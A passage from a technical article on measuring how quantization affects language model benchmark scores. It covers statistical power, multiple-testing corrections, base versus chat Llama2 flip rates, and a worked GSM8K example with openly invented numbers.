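In every case, HumanEval has far too few problems to reliably detect a 2-point drop. GSM8K has enough only if the flip rate is below about 7%. At the 18.5% flip rate found for Llama2-70B, GSM8K can reliably detect only drops of about 3.3 points or more. Without pairing the two models' results on each item, detecting a 2-point drop from a score near 50% would take about 9,800 items per model.

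An evaluator who can't get more problems can reduce sampling noise by drawing several responses to each one and comparing the two versions' success rates problem by problem. Kurtić and colleagues drew 20 responses per problem for the small AIME test.

Testing many formats makes it more likely that a difference will look significant by chance, which is also the problem with picking a winner from many results. With 13 independent tests at the 5% level, there is about a 49% chance that at least one looks significant even if nothing has changed. Abbas and colleagues use the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. With 13 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/13, or about 0.004, to count as significant.

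### Do base and tuned models lose equally?

Quantization results for a tuned model may not carry over to its base model. The most direct evidence for this comes from Dutta and colleagues, who tested the base and tuned versions of Llama2 on MMLU at three sizes. The table shows the results with bitsandbytes' 4-bit setting.

| Size | Base, change in points | Chat, change in points | Base, flips | Chat, flips |
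|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −3.2 | −1.5 | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| 13B | −2.0 | −1.3 | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| 70B | −0.8 | −0.8 | 7.9% | 5.7% |

The base models flipped more answers than the chat models at every size, with GPTQ and AWQ too. Accuracy losses were less consistent. The base model lost more in six of the nine combinations of 4-bit method and model size, often by only a fraction of a point. The gap was widest with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method that also rounds activations, where the 7B base model lost 8.0 points and the chat model lost 2.4. Tuning may make a model more confident in its choice of letter, which would widen the margins and reduce flips, but the study reports margins only for the chat models.

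On GSM8K, the 70B base and chat models had almost the same flip rate when quantized to 4 bits. The base model's score fell by 2.1 points and the chat model's rose by 0.9, but neither change is statistically significant.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tracked quantization error over the training of SmolLM3. The error stayed roughly constant for most of pretraining. It rose sharply near the end, when the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The researchers think the model settles into a region where small changes to the weights do more harm. In their own experiments with a 160-million-parameter model, the error after this final phase was about the same whether training had used 10 billion or 100 billion tokens. Quantization may therefore damage an early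 checkpoint less than it damages the finished base model.

They also quantized SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each later training stage. Training on long texts reduced the damage from quantization, mid-training on reasoning increased it a lot, and supervised tuning and preference training reduced it again. If other models follow this pattern, a base model released right after mid-training would lose more from quantization than its tuned version, which fits the higher flip rates in Llama2.

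This evidence covers one model on 12 multiple-choice tests. The measure also exaggerates some of the rise, because the researchers divide the loss in accuracy by the original model's error rate, which shrinks as a model improves. A fall from 60% to 54% counts as a 15% loss, while a fall from 80% to 74% counts as 30%.

Comparing separate studies doesn't establish whether quantization hurts base models more than tuned ones either. With 4-bit GPTQ, what was probably a base model lost 5.5 points on GSM8K in Zhou and colleagues' study, while the tuned Llama-3.1-8B lost none in Kurtić and colleagues' study. But the second study also used better calibration data, a more careful way of setting the rounding range, and a different prompt. The known results suggest that base models may be somewhat more fragile, but they don't support a fixed correction for estimating a base model's loss from a tuned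 model's. An evaluator who needs the answer for a particular base model has to quantize and test that model.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what 4-bit quantization does to a base model on GSM8K. Both versions get the same eight examples, token limit and batches, and always write the most likely next token. These are invented results:

| Measure | 16-bit | 4-bit | Change |
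|---|---|---|---|
| Strict match | 41.0% | 33.0% | −8.0 |
| Tolerant extraction, after cutting off new problems | 46.0% | 44.6% | −1.4 |
| Outputs cut off before an answer | 1.0% | 1.3% | +0.3 |

Most of the large drop in strict scores disappears when the evaluator accepts answers in any common form. The 4-bit model scores lower under strict scoring mainly because it writes the hash signs less often. The few additional cut-off outputs account for at most 0.3 points of the remaining drop.

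With tolerant extraction, 89 problems go from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.15, and the 95% range for the change runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 0.4. The evaluator then reads 40 of the 159 flipped pairs, 20 losses and 20 gains, to check that the solutions themselves changed. They changed in 38 pairs. In the other two, the extraction rule misread one version, which produced one false loss and one false gain. The evaluator can report that quantization lowered the score by about 1.4 points, that the true loss could be between zero and about 3 points, and that anyone who relies on the hash signs to extract answers will see a much larger drop.
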